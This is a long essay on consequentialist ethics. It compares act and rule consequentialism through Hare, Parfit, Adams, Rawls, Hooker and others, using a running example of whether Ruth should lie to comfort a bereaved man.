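Hare agreed with Smart about the criterion but came to think that "rules of thumb" was too weak a name for the rules people need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that he distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person thinks like an "archangel", who gives equal weight to everyone's preferences and works out what will satisfy them best. At the intuitive level, she thinks like a "prole", who follows fairly simple principles and has strong feelings about them. These are roles, not classes of people, and everyone has to learn when to play each.

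Critical thinkers choose the principles that people should use at the intuitive level. They should judge a principle mainly by its acceptance utility, the good that results when people accept it, rather than its observance utility, the good that results when people do what it prescribes. A principle that allowed adultery when a marriage was already breaking up might do more good than a complete ban if everyone applied it correctly. But would-be seducers would persuade themselves that the marriage in question was breaking up, so people's acceptance of the complete ban might do more good.

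McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, sets out Hare's advice that people should think critically when they are choosing principles to live by or teach, when two principles conflict, and when they have no principle for the case. They should preferably do this at leisure, when nothing tempts them to "cook" their reasoning in their own favour. In Hare's example of a conflict, a man has promised his family a picnic, but an old friend turns up for just that day and wants to see the town.

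Ruth's honesty conflicts with another good principle, kindness to the bereaved. If she has time to think, Hare's theory allows her to think critically, and critical thinking favours the lie. If Tom asks on the doorstep and expects an answer at once, she will probably do better to stick to honesty.

Hare expects well-brought-up people to feel guilty about breaking such a principle even when they are right to break it. If Ruth could lie without guilt, her honesty would not survive much temptation. So she should be brought up to feel guilty about lying, and the guilt won't disappear on the rare occasions when lying is right. Hare calls this feeling compunction and distinguishes it from remorse, which he thinks is out of place when a person had good grounds for breaking the principle. For Ruth, compunction is a side effect of a character that does 100 units more good than the alternative. If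 she felt nothing after lying to Tom, that would be a sign that she was not firmly honest.

This gives Hare a reply to the objection that utilitarianism has appalling implications. In a standard example, a sheriff can prevent a mob from lynching several suspects by having one of them executed. Hare can say that critical thinkers would want sheriffs to find this unthinkable. We should therefore expect to be horrified by the execution if utilitarianism is true, so our horror is not evidence against it.

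Hare's critics doubt that people can move between the levels as he describes. McDonough argues that principles conflict, or fail to cover a case, so often that people would have to think critically much of the time, and would keep reaching conclusions they were brought up to find abhorrent. He cites the British philosopher J. O. Urmson, who denied that the picnic involves a conflict of rules. On Urmson's view, most people would weigh several considerations, of which the general good might be only one. Hare can accept frequent critical thinking about picnics, since people are rarely tempted to deceive themselves about them. The objection is stronger for lying, because honesty often conflicts with kindness.

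Williams's doubt that one mind can hold both views also applies to Hare's levels, and Mackie shared it. Hare, who had been an artillery officer in the Second World War, answered that a commander in battle can think at once about tactics, victory, and principles such as concentration of force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this comparison suits rules of thumb, but Hare wanted people to be more strongly attached to their principles than that. A commander who wins by scattering his forces feels no compunction, whereas Ruth can feel it only if she thinks that lying to Tom was bad in some way even though it was right. Hare could allow her a notion of badness that she uses only in everyday thinking, but when she thinks critically she will see that the archangel does not need it.

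### Parfit: blameless wrongdoing

Hare explains why Ruth might feel guilty after doing the right thing, whereas Parfit explains why she might do the wrong thing and have no reason to feel guilty. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes Clare, a consequentialist who can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger much greater benefits. She freely helps her child because she loves him. She believes this is wrong because it makes the outcome worse, even if parental love is part of what makes outcomes good. But strong love for one's children belongs to most of the best sets of motives. Since it would be wrong for Clare to make herself lose this love, she concludes that she deserves no blame for acting on it. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing.

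If Ruth tells Tom the truth, she can defend herself in the same way. She does 30 units less good than she could have, but she acts from an honesty that it would be wrong for her to lose. Parfit denies that this makes "wrong" an empty word. Clare does believe that her act makes the outcome worse, and in most other cases she would blame herself for doing what she believed to be wrong. Blame also has consequences, so a consequentialist should blame people only when this makes things go better.

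Parfit also considers a case with higher stakes, in which Clare saves her child's life instead of the lives of several strangers. It might have been better overall if she had never loved her child. Similarly, if lying to Tom would do 300 units more good than telling him the truth, the flexible character would do 1,200 units of good over Ruth's life and firm honesty only 1,000. Clare can answer that she had no reason to expect such an emergency when she let herself love her child, and that she could not have stopped loving him in time to save the strangers. A love that stopped whenever more lives were at stake might be better, but human beings are not capable of it.

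This answer may work less well for honesty, which is probably easier to adjust than love. Many honest people would lie to a murderer about where his victim was hiding, and their colleagues trust them no less for it. If Ruth could have had a character like that, she cannot claim that refusing to ever lie is part of one of the best characters open to her.

Another objection is that Clare cannot avoid wrongdoing. If she became a "pure do-gooder", someone who always tries to do the most good, her everyday acts would be right, but becoming such a person would be wrong. If she keeps her love, she will sometimes act wrongly. Many philosophers think that people can have a duty to do something only if they can do it. Parfit replies that this principle is most plausible as a claim about blame, and that Clare can always avoid doing anything that deserves blame.

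Parfit rejects the simpler view that an act cannot be wrong if it comes from a disposition the person ought to have. In his example, a criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man appears in an obscene film. The film could wreck the man's public career, and the criminal will later use it to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes. The man ought to let the criminal make the film to save his children, although he knows he will then give in to the blackmail. It would also be wrong for him to rid himself of the disposition to give in, because the gang will kill the children if he escapes the blackmail by giving up his career. Yet if he refused to help with a crime, the criminal would ruin his career but leave the children alone. So he acts wrongly when he helps, even though he ought to be disposed to help.

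A defender of Ruth could object that the two dispositions are good for different reasons. The man's willingness to give in is good only because of a threat, whereas honesty is good largely because of the truthful acts it leads to. Perhaps an act is right if it comes from a disposition that is good largely because of the acts it leads to. But anyone who says this no longer judges each act by its own consequences.

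### Adams at Chartres, and Feldman's reply

Adams illustrates the conflict between the best motives and the best acts with a low-stakes case. Jack, an art lover, is visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time and wants to see all of it. He stays all day, spending a long time in front of some choir screen carvings that he will hardly remember. He knows that he will miss dinner and have to drive for hours in the dark as a result, so by the act-utilitarian standard he stays too long. But if he had cared more about maximizing well-being than about seeing everything, he would have enjoyed the whole visit less.

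The American philosopher Fred Feldman put numbers on the case, which Skidmore (2017) reports in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Might'?*.

| What Jack wants most | Morning | Afternoon | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To see everything | 10 | −2 (he stays) | 8 |
| To maximize well-being | 5 | 2 (he leaves early) | 7 |

Jack's enthusiasm is the better motive, but it leads to a worse afternoon. Adams points out that the morning's 10 units cannot justify staying late, because they come from Jack's enthusiasm and not from his staying. Nor is staying late an unavoidable part of an earlier, right decision. Even if Jack had once taken a course in "capriciousness training" to cure himself of being too conscientious, he would still have a new choice to make at Chartres. Unlike someone who has jumped from a burning building and cannot avoid hitting the ground, Jack can leave the choir screen whenever he wants.

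Adams worries that this makes wrongdoing trivial. If Jack has the best motives, he will hardly care that he is acting wrongly, and an obligation that good people may take so lightly does not look like a moral obligation. Adams therefore suggests that we have a duty to do something only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it, a view he calls conscience utilitarianism. Such a conscience would not object to what Jack does but would object to shoplifting, even when it did very little harm. Adams leaves open whether it would object to a lie that did the most good. If it would, Ruth should tell Tom the truth, but the consequences of her act would no longer settle what was right.

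Skidmore thinks act utilitarians can accept that some wrongs are trivial. Suppose Jack hears a guide say that the cathedral burned in 1194, doesn't bother to write it down, and later tells a friend that it was 1195. Rational people care about truth, but Jack is not irrational for having a false belief he could easily have avoided. Similarly, good people can care about acting rightly without worrying over every small failure. This is a good defence of Jack, who harms only himself, and only slightly, but a weaker defence of Ruth, because it would be callous of her to treat Tom's misery as a small failure.

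Feldman denied that there was any conflict. He asked which of the lives open to a person contains the most well-being, and held that she ought to have the motives and do the acts that belong to that life. If Jack cannot leave early while he is set on seeing everything, his best possible day is worth 8 units and includes staying late, so he acts rightly by staying. If he can have his enthusiastic morning and still leave early, his best possible day is worth 12, and he ought to leave. Similarly, Ruth ought to lie to Tom and remain firmly honest if she can do both, and ought to tell him the truth if she cannot.

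Skidmore objects that Feldman confuses what people cannot do with what they will not do. For example, Skidmore is not going to the cinema this week because none of the films appeals to him, but he is able to go. The mistake matters more in the case of Angela, who is lazy and malevolent. If she tried to improve, she would only make things worse, so her motives are the best she can have. She drives past a toddler drowning in a paddling pool. If her motives make her unable to stop, then by Feldman's reasoning she does nothing wrong when she drives on.

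McDougal (2022), in *When a Free Act Costs a Motive*, defends a version of Feldman's reply that avoids this problem. Jack may be free to leave early but would do so only if he had a different motive. McDougal argues that the bad effects of having that motive count against leaving, so leaving, though possible, is not the best thing he can do. Likewise, if Ruth could lie to Tom only by becoming less honest, we should count that loss of honesty against lying.

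The size of that loss depends on when she has to choose. By the afternoon Jack has already had his splendid morning, and a change of motive cannot spoil it. McDougal therefore imagines that Jack has a companion whom the slightest sign of calculation would upset, so that changing his motive for even a moment would do harm. Ruth has likewise already done much of the good her honesty will ever do. Suppose that over the rest of her life it will do 50 units more good than a flexible character would. If lying to Tom meant losing her honesty for ever, she would lose 50 units to gain 30, so she should tell the truth. If there were only a 20% chance of losing it, the expected loss would be 10 units, so she should lie.

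Whether one lie corrupts an honest person is a question for psychologists. In 2016 Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues found that people who could profit by lying in a laboratory game told bigger lies as the game went on. When lying helped only their partner, at their own expense, the lies did not grow. One game is weak evidence about lifelong habits, but it suggests that Ruth would risk less by lying to comfort Tom than by lying for her own benefit.

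### Judging everything by its results

Feldman removes the conflict by judging whole lives, but other consequentialists accept that the best motives can lead to acts that are not the best. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith named this view "global consequentialism" in 2000. Ord (2008), in *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything*, describes it as assessing acts, rules, motives and everything else by their consequences. By this standard Ruth has the right character and her parents may have been right to teach her never to lie, but she would still be wrong to tell Tom the truth. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, thinks most consequentialists, past and present, have been sympathetic to something like this view.

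In a dissertation passage quoted in the blog post *Ord on Global Consequentialism* (2009), Ord argues that global consequentialism lets consequentialists directly answer questions about the best motives, the best government and the best way to decide. The post suggests that this rhetoric is overstated. An act utilitarian can already ask which motives it would be best to encourage. Global consequentialism adds a judgement about the motives people actually have, like Adams's comparison of Martha and Mary, but it gives Ruth no new help in deciding what to say to Tom.

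Bart Streumer objected, in *Can consequentialism cover everything?* (2003), that consequentialism cannot assess everything in this way. In a case like Ruth's, this view implies that she ought to be firmly honest and that she ought to lie to Tom. If she ought to do each, she ought to do both. But people ought to do only what they can, and she cannot do both. Streumer concludes that consequentialism can assess only things that belong to a combination a person can bring about. If Ruth cannot be firmly honest and lie to Tom, her best possible combination is to be honest and tell him the truth, which does 1,000 units of good.

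Campbell Brown answered in *Blameless wrongdoing and agglomeration* (2005) that the argument depends on the step from "each" to "both", called agglomeration, and that global consequentialists can reject this step. They have some reason to, because the two judgments rest on different comparisons. We judge Ruth's character by comparing the lives that different characters would lead to, including what she would tell Tom in each, but we judge her answer to Tom with her character taken as given. We should not be surprised, then, if nobody can act on both results. Streumer agreed that his argument needed agglomeration but denied that rejecting it was enough to save global consequentialism.

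The argument also has force only if Ruth can lie to Tom, and can be honest, but cannot do both. If an honest person cannot lie to Tom, then lying is not one of Ruth's options, and no act utilitarian would say that she ought to do it. If an honest person can lie to him, Ruth can be honest and lie. McDougal's version of the case meets the condition because Ruth could lie, but only by becoming a different sort of person. The blog post *Acts and Meta-Acts* (2009) explains why this matters, in reply to Streumer's claim that, for a consequentialist, there is no important difference between doing something and bringing it about that one does it. Bringing it about can have extra effects. If Ruth turned herself into someone who would lie to Tom, she would probably tell other lies too.

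*The Ambitions of Consequentialism* argues that consequentialists should judge only actions, because other ethical concepts concern what we have reason to feel. Suppose a dictator will shoot his prisoners unless people admire him. Admiring him would be very useful, but this does not make him admirable. Similarly, whether Ruth deserves blame seems to depend on what she cared about when she answered Tom, not on whether blaming her would do any good. Parfit's judgement that Clare is blameless may still be correct, since most of us think loving one's child is no reason for blame. But we would think so even if blaming parents for this made them more generous to strangers.

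### The gap between making a rule and following it

So far Ruth has been dealing with her own character, but many rules come from parents, employers and lawmakers. It can be rational for a rule-maker to want everyone always to follow a rule, even though it is not rational for each of them always to follow it. Larry Alexander, an American legal philosopher, called this "the gap" in 1991.

Suppose a hospital director forbids nurses to lie to patients' families. Over the years, 100 nurses each become convinced that a lie would do 30 units more good than the truth. Forty of them are right, but the other 60 are wrong, and their lies would do 30 units less good than the truth. If all 100 lie, the total will be 600 units lower than if they all obey the rule. The director cannot tell which nurses are right, so she should want all of them to obey. But each nurse decides only her own case, and she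 believes that lying is best there.

The gap narrows if the nurses learn these figures. A nurse with no special reason to trust her judgement should conclude that she has a 40% chance of being right, and tell the truth. But many people think their judgement is better than average, and some of them are correct. By the act-utilitarian standard, a nurse with good evidence that she is one of the 40 ought to lie, though the director still has good reason to want a rule that forbids it.

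The director could punish every nurse who lies, which would give all the nurses another reason to obey. But if she learns that a particular lie did good, punishing the nurse helps only by deterring others, and she will be tempted to make an exception. She could also insist that the rule is always right, but that is untrue. Alexander and Emily Sherwin argued in 1994 that rule-makers cannot avoid some deception of this kind.

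The gap can also exist within one person's life. When Ruth was young and deciding what sort of person to become, she could see, like the director, that a firm rule would do more good than her judgement over a long series of cases. When Tom asks his question, she is like a nurse with one case in front of her.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer, another American legal philosopher, discussed a similar mismatch, which he called the asymmetry of authority. On his account, rules are generalisations that people apply even when doing so does not serve the rule's purpose. A restaurant may ban dogs because dogs annoy customers. The ban keeps out a well-behaved dog but not a screeching parrot. A waiter who decided each time whether the animal would annoy anyone would not be following the rule.

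Schauer also described a compromise in which the person judges each case on its merits but counts any damage to the rule as a reason against breaking it. This is close to what Smart recommends. Ruth would compare Tom's 30 units with the damage to her honesty, and she might misjudge both. Schauer thought that a rule could carry weight of its own, so that only an especially strong reason would override it. If Ruth lied only when at least 100 units seemed to be at stake, she would lie to the murderer and tell Tom the truth, and she would avoid many mistaken lies over small matters. But she would still knowingly do 30 units less good in Tom's case.

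David Gauthier tried to close the gap by changing the account of what makes an act rational. His *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is about self-interest, not the general good. He argued that people do better if they are disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition, because they can often tell who is likely to cooperate. He also claimed that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when breaking an agreement would be more advantageous. If the same reasoning applied to well-being, Ruth would be right to tell Tom the truth because she was right to become honest.

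Parfit rejects this kind of reasoning. He thinks the man who drugged himself so that a robber's threats would not work on him was rational to take the drug but behaved irrationally under its influence. In 1994 Gauthier accepted a narrower principle, that people should carry out a plan only if adopting and carrying it out leaves them better off than they would have been without it. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack fails this test, because its threat did not prevent the attack. Ruth passes a utilitarian version of the test, because a life of firm honesty does 1,000 units of good even if she tells Tom the truth, while the flexible life would have done 930.

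Gauthier's narrower test separates honesty from revenge, as most people would want. But it compares two whole lives, and by the time Tom asks his question, Ruth has already lived most of hers. Whatever she tells him, people have already benefited from her honesty. A utilitarian who uses this test has to explain why those benefits should count in favour of telling Tom the truth when her answer can't affect them.

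## Rules as the test of right and wrong: rule consequentialism's answer to conflict

A utilitarian who thinks Ruth should tell Tom the truth needs a reason that does not depend on the good her honesty has already done. Rule consequentialists offer one by judging acts by whether they follow the best rules, and judging rules by their results. If the best rules for a society require Ruth to be truthful, she acts rightly when she tells Tom the truth, even though a lie would have done more good. Parfit would call her answer blameless wrongdoing, but rule consequentialists do not consider it wrong.

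An act utilitarian will ask why anyone should judge rules by one standard and acts by another. The American philosopher John Rawls, later famous for *A Theory of Justice*, gave an influential answer early in his career.

### Rawls on practices

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, imagines a boy who asks his father why a certain man is in jail. The father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put others in jail at all, the father says that it protects good people from bad ones. A judge looks back at what the man did, while a legislator deciding whether to have prisons looks ahead to the good they will do. Utilitarian reasons can therefore support the institution of punishment even though judges punish people only for breaking the law.

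Rawls uses this distinction to answer the British philosopher E. F. Carritt, who had objected that utilitarians would have to hang an innocent man if this would stop a wave of cruel crimes and everyone believed him guilty. Rawls asks who would have the authority to do this. If officials may frame innocent people whenever they think it useful, they work within an institution, which Rawls names "telishment", and utilitarians must judge that institution as a whole. The officials would be hard to check, and whenever a court convicted someone, people would wonder whether he was guilty and whether they might be next. Punishment deters because people know the penalty in advance and can avoid it, as they can with a price. Telishment would be like a price system in which prices changed at random and customers learned them only after agreeing to buy.

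Rawls treats promises similarly. When people promise, they give up the freedom to do whatever later seems best, so that others can make plans. The practice allows some excuses, such as that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences, but not the excuse that something else would have been slightly better. If Nora gave her neighbour that reason for going to the food bank, Rawls would doubt that she knew what a promise was. He says the same of a son who makes a secret promise to his dying father about the estate. The son may ask whether the practice itself should let people out of secret promises, but he will find that it should not, because if it did, nobody could give the dying the assurance they want.

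Rawls thinks philosophers miss this because they picture every rule as a summary of past decisions. People work out what is best in many similar cases, write down the usual answer, and may set it aside whenever they like. Some rules are like this, but others create the activity they govern. Without the rules of baseball, a person could swing a piece of wood but could not strike out. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole on this occasion, people would assume he was joking.

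This argument gives Ruth little help, since people can deceive each other without any practice like baseball. Rawls's own example of a summary rule concerns what to tell a dying patient who asks about his illness. Nor does the argument settle what Nora should do. A batter cannot have four strikes, but he can walk off the field. Nora can likewise break her promise while knowing exactly what a promise is, and a sheriff can frame an innocent man while knowing that his office forbids it. Rawls shows that they cannot use the rules of the practice to defend themselves. To show that they act wrongly, we need a theory on which good rules determine what is wrong.

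### Hooker's ideal code

Brad Hooker developed a version of rule consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). On his account, an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that could be expected to do the most good if the great majority of each new generation accepted it. If two codes do equally well, people should follow the one closer to conventional morality, because large changes tend to have unexpected bad effects.

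Like Hare, Hooker judges rules by the results of accepting them, which include what people feel and expect as well as what they do. For example, people may sleep better if they know that their neighbours would be ashamed to steal. The effort of teaching and learning the rules also counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a simple code, A, with a more complicated and demanding one, B. Once people have accepted them, B does 5 units more good than A. But teaching A takes away 1 unit and teaching B takes away 7, so A is better by 1 unit overall.

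Hooker counts only the burden of teaching children who have not yet learned any moral code. Otherwise a sexist society would have a reason to keep its sexist rules, because its members would find it hard to give them up. He sets the great majority at 90%, partly because a society where everybody kept the rules would gain nothing from teaching rules about punishment. He accepts that any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.

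The resulting code includes familiar rules against attacking innocent people, stealing, lying and breaking promises. It also requires people to help others, but not to make endless sacrifices, because teaching children to care about strangers as much as themselves would be too great a burden. Since the code lets people give some priority to those they love, Juan probably does nothing wrong when he visits Linda with money that could have helped to dig a well. Railton, by contrast, had to say that Juan acted wrongly, though from a good character.

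In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker considers the argument that people should accept rule consequentialism because doing so would produce the most good. He thinks this begs the question against people who deny that morality is all about results, and confuses a useful theory with a true one. He argues instead that rule consequentialism fits our firmest moral convictions and gives them an impartial justification. Someone who trusts utilitarianism more than those convictions will not be persuaded. As Chappell (2022) argues in *Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, matching our intuitions about cases matters less than understanding what is really important, and a rule consequentialist must sometimes put a rule ahead of people's well-being.

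### Rule worship and incoherence

Smart's charge of rule worship is most damaging when following a rule would have terrible results. Suppose Ruth knows where a murderer's intended victim is hiding, and the murderer will find him unless she lies. A theory that required her to tell the truth would plainly put rules before people. Hooker replies that the best code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules, so Ruth must lie to the murderer. But the disaster rule applies only when far more good is at stake than usual, so she must still tell Tom the truth unless his misery counts as a disaster.

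Whether an outcome counts as a disaster probably depends on which rule someone would have to break to prevent it. Avoiding a serious injury might justify a lie but not an assault on an innocent person. Critics complain that this leaves the theory vague, but Fiona Woollard argues that admitting some vagueness does not weaken it.

The disaster rule also leaves a smaller version of Smart's objection unanswered. Suppose a loss of 100 units of good counts as a disaster. If Ruth could do 99 units more good by lying, she must still tell the truth, and Smart can ask why. She can't answer that telling the truth does more good, because it doesn't. The incoherence objection is that if she gives some other reason, she seems to have abandoned the standard she used to choose the rule.

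Hooker answers that neither the theory nor the people who accept it need have an overriding aim of maximising the good. A person might want above all to act in ways she can defend impartially, and think that following the best code is how to do this. Suppose a clinic sees patients in order of arrival because this causes the least trouble overall. One patient could slip past an inattentive receptionist and save an hour with little harm to anyone. She is not inconsistent if she waits her turn, because she never aimed to minimise waiting time and she wants to treat the other patients fairly.

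This reply shows that a rule consequentialist can be consistent, but not that she has a good reason to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. *Act and Rule Consequentialism* (Suikkanen 2024) reports that several critics have made this point. One of them, Alex Rajczi, tried to improve Hooker's answer by turning it into an account of our reasons, but concluded that even this version only asserts that we have those reasons.

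David Copp defended rule consequentialism in *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted* (2020). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the theory may follow from the view that morality is a social practice with a particular function. That would help explain why rules should settle what is morally wrong, since a system of shared rules could perform that function. Hooker replies that we would first have to accept this view of morality, and that we should judge it by how well it fits our moral convictions. Smart could grant that morality is such a practice and still ask why Ruth should do what it requires when Tom would be better off if she didn't.

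### Does the theory collapse into act utilitarianism?

The disaster rule is one exception to the rule against lying, and it seems natural to add more. David Lyons, in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), argued that the simplest versions of rule utilitarianism require exactly the same acts as act utilitarianism. Whenever stealing would do more good than not stealing, "don't steal except in cases like this one" seems to be a better rule than "don't steal". If we keep adding exceptions until no such case remains, the rule will forbid only the thefts that act utilitarians condemn.

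The argument wrongly assumes that adding exceptions to a rule does no harm. Suppose that a plain rule against stealing does 100 units of good. Four exceptions, such as taking a boat to save someone from drowning, would add 10, 6, 3 and 1 units if everyone applied them perfectly. But each exception also does 4 units of harm, because children have to learn it, some thieves persuade themselves that it covers them, and owners feel less secure.

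| Exceptions in the rule | Good done if exceptions cost nothing | Good done after costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One | 110 | 106 |
| Two | 116 | 108 |
| Three | 119 | 107 |
| Four | 120 | 104 |

If adding exceptions to the rule against stealing had no drawbacks, each one would improve it. Once we count the drawbacks, the best rule has only two exceptions. Someone whose case falls under a third exception, which the best rule leaves out, would do more good by stealing, but Hooker's theory forbids it. How far the theory differs from act utilitarianism therefore depends on how badly people learn and apply complicated rules. If people learned rules perfectly and never deceived themselves, the best code would contain many more exceptions.

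Even if adding exceptions to rules had no drawbacks, rule consequentialism and act utilitarianism could still differ, as Podgorski (2018) explains in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*. Whiff and Poof do the most good if both push their buttons, so "push" is the best rule for the pair. If neither pushes, both break this rule yet satisfy act utilitarianism. But if Poof is not going to push, Whiff can follow the rule only by pushing alone, which is the worst thing he can do.

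### When other people do not keep the rules

If everyone were a pacifist, nobody would suffer violence, so a theory that asks which rules would be best if everyone accepted them seems to recommend pacifism. But a pacifist among aggressors cannot protect himself or anyone else. Parfit called this the ideal-world objection.

The obvious remedy is a conditional rule, such as "never use violence unless someone else does so first, and then defend people", but a theory based only on universal compliance gives no reason to prefer this rule to plain pacifism. If everyone complied, nobody would ever use violence first, so the two rules would have the same results. The rule "never use violence unless someone else does so first, and then kill as many people as you can" would have the same results too.

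Hooker discusses a case closer to everyday life. Ten people fall from a ship, and ten others on deck could each throw lifejackets to them. I throw one, but nobody else does. If everyone followed the code, it would need to require only one lifejacket from each person to save everybody. But if I stop at one while the others do nothing, nine people drown.

Hooker's theory avoids the worst of these results. He assumes that only 90% of people accept the code, so it must include rules for dealing with those who do not. The disaster rule also requires me to go on throwing lifejackets, but it does not help in milder cases. Suikkanen describes a fishing village where everyone uses small nets. If they all bought trawlers, the fish would run out, so the best code seems to require small nets. But a single trawler would leave plenty of fish, and its owner could use the extra income to help the village.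 Nothing terrible will happen if nobody buys one, so the disaster rule does not apply, and buying the trawler remains wrong even though it would do good.

Other rule consequentialists have tried different rates of acceptance. Holly Smith considered judging each rule at the rate at which it works best. Michael Ridge proposed averaging each rule's results over all rates, and Parfit proposed choosing rules that do best at every rate. These proposals face a difficulty because a rate does not specify who accepts the rule. Podgorski's example is a rule that the richest tenth of the population should give half their income to charity. At 90% acceptance, the results are excellent if the other 10% are the poorest people and negligible if they are the richest.

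### Worlds nobody can bring about

Podgorski argues that changing the assumed rate of acceptance cannot solve the problem. He imagines two devices. The first does an enormous amount of good if everyone accepts a rule to do a jumping jack at noon. The second destroys the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while some people do not accept the rule. Some people do not accept it, and nobody can change this. The rule has the best results if everyone accepts it, so a theory that assumes universal acceptance requires me to do the jumping jack and destroy the universe. If we set the assumed rate at 90%, Podgorski can make the first device respond to 90% acceptance instead. He can also make it respond only to a rule that has no exception for disasters.

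The same problem arises in cases less strange than these devices. Pacifism has excellent results when everyone adopts it but can have terrible ones when only a few people do. Podgorski concludes that the trouble comes from judging what I should do by situations that my own choices cannot bring about. A rule consequentialist could let the actual results of my act override everything else, but then the theory threatens to turn into act consequentialism. Otherwise, the theory can require me to do something disastrous because of remote possibilities.

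Chappell argues that rules that are good to accept may not be good to follow. In one example, an evil demon will torture everyone unless we come to approve of torturing puppies. Approval alone satisfies the demon, so nobody has any reason to torture a puppy, but the best code to accept would permit it. Kavka's country, which prevents an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, is a more realistic case. If only an unconditional commitment will deter the enemy, the best rule to accept may require a retaliation that kills millions of people and saves nobody. Judging rules only by the acts they lead to might avoid this result, but Chappell thinks that someone who does so might as well treat the rules as useful guides and keep the act-utilitarian criterion.

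In *Solving the ideal worlds problem* (2021), Caleb Perl tries to save rule consequentialism by leaving out imaginary situations. He proposes judging a rule by the good and bad actually caused by the acts it classifies as right. Suppose the sheriff who faces a lynch mob could save five people by framing one innocent man, and nobody would find out. One sheriff cannot destroy public trust in the courts, so an act utilitarian has reason to recommend the frame-up. But fair trials together have created that trust. Perl credits this good to a rule requiring fair trials, so the sheriff must keep the rule.

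*Does the Patterned View Avoid the Ideal Worlds Objection?* (Rumbold 2024) argues that it does not. Rumbold imagines a game show in which two players save many lives if both press green, fewer if both press red, and none if they press different buttons. All earlier players have pressed green, so following the rule "press green" has actually done a great deal of good. Now one player's partner truthfully says that she will not press green. Perl's view still seems to require the player to press green, in which case nobody is saved. Chappell adds that a rule could permit both good acts and terrible ones. If people had so far done only the good ones, the rule would look excellent.

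Perl, in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, accepts that a device nobody ever sets off cannot change our duties. But he rejects objections that rely on our intuitions about strange changes to the actual world. Comparing the effects of different rules is difficult empirical work, of the kind a development economist might do, and critics cannot assume they know what our duties would be if those effects were different. He appeals instead to the long human experience that Mill described. This would explain why we can trust our convictions about promises more than our convictions about gremlins and buried devices. But the game show involves no gremlins or buried devices, and most of us are confident that pressing green there is a mistake.

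### Suikkanen's way of sorting the cases

These objections do not show that people should always break a rule when doing so would have better results. Most people think I should throw the extra lifejackets, but that a surgeon should not kill a healthy orphan to save five patients with her organs. Suikkanen tries to explain both judgements by combining act and rule consequentialism.

He starts with two ways of valuing outcomes. An impartial observer, who never has to act, ranks them by well-being and perhaps other goods that matter equally from everyone's point of view. An agent should count all these goods too, but for her an outcome is also better if she has acted from a virtue. The right act is the one whose outcome is best relative to the agent.

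The best code helps determine which traits are virtues. Following Hooker, Suikkanen requires a virtue to pass two tests. It must have good results where other people share it, which means it matches part of the best code. It must also be desirable in the actual world, both for the person who has it and for the people around her. The table shows how he applies these tests to five cases. In the jumping-jack case, a gremlin will make everyone very happy if they all accept the rule, but will give everyone a mild headache if someone does a jumping jack while others reject it.

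| Case | What the best code seems to require | Suikkanen's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifejackets | Throw one | Throw more, because nine lives outweigh the value of doing only one's fair share |
| Fishing | Use a small net | Use the large net, because the benefit to the village outweighs the value of keeping the rule |
| Jumping jack | Do one at noon | Do not, because a habit that only causes headaches is no virtue |
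| Transplant | Do not kill the orphan | Keep the rule, because the value of acting justly outweighs the lives saved |
| Promise to take one's two children to the park | Keep the promise | Keep it, although taking the neighbour's three children would do slightly more good |

This gives Ruth a reason to tell Tom the truth that doesn't depend on rule worship. Her honesty passes both tests, so the value of acting honestly may be greater than the 30 units of good she could do by lying. In the murderer's case she should lie, because a life is at stake.

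The verdicts depend on how much value virtuous acts have. If each life counts as 1 unit, doing one's fair share on the ship must be worth less than 9 units, but refusing to kill the orphan must be worth more than 4, since operating would save five people and kill one. The theory does not fix these numbers. Suikkanen admits that if virtue has little value, the theory becomes act consequentialism, and that if virtue has great value, it becomes almost pure rule consequentialism. He would set the weights by consulting our convictions about cases. The theory can then fit those convictions, but we cannot use it to decide who is right when people disagree about a hard case.

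This view also poses a problem for utilitarians. An impartial observer who ranks outcomes by well-being would still hope that Ruth lied. She has most reason to tell the truth only because her own honesty counts for more from her point of view than from anyone else's. Few utilitarians would accept that, since they think the same facts about well-being should guide everybody.

### Gray's Mill, and Gray against Mill

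John Gray, a British political philosopher, found a different way to protect rules in Mill. In *Mill on Liberty: A Defence* (1983), he argued that Mill was an indirect utilitarian. On his reading, Mill used the principle of utility to judge how well human life goes as a whole, not to tell people what to do in each case. People who pursue the general happiness directly tend to defeat their own aim, so they need other principles to guide their conduct. One is the principle of liberty, which allows society to restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

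Suppose that 10,000 people in a town each lose 1 unit of well-being because they dislike the worship of a small sect. Each of the sect's 50 members would lose 100 units if it were suppressed. An official who added up the figures would suppress it, for a gain of 5,000 units. On Gray's reading, Mill would not let the official make this calculation. The sect harms nobody's vital interests, which Gray takes to be security and autonomy, and these interests ground rights that bar direct appeals to utility. In *On Liberty*, Mill based his case on utility founded on "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being".

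Mill's texts only partly support so firm a bar. He wrote in *Utilitarianism* that we call an act wrong only if we think the person deserves some punishment for it, even if only from his own conscience. This suggests that something other than the results of each act decides what is wrong. But he also compared ordinary moral rules to landmarks and direction-posts, which Rawls took to mean that Mill saw them as summaries of experience. Mill even held that stealing food or medicine to save a life could be a duty, an exception that Hooker's disaster rule would also allow.

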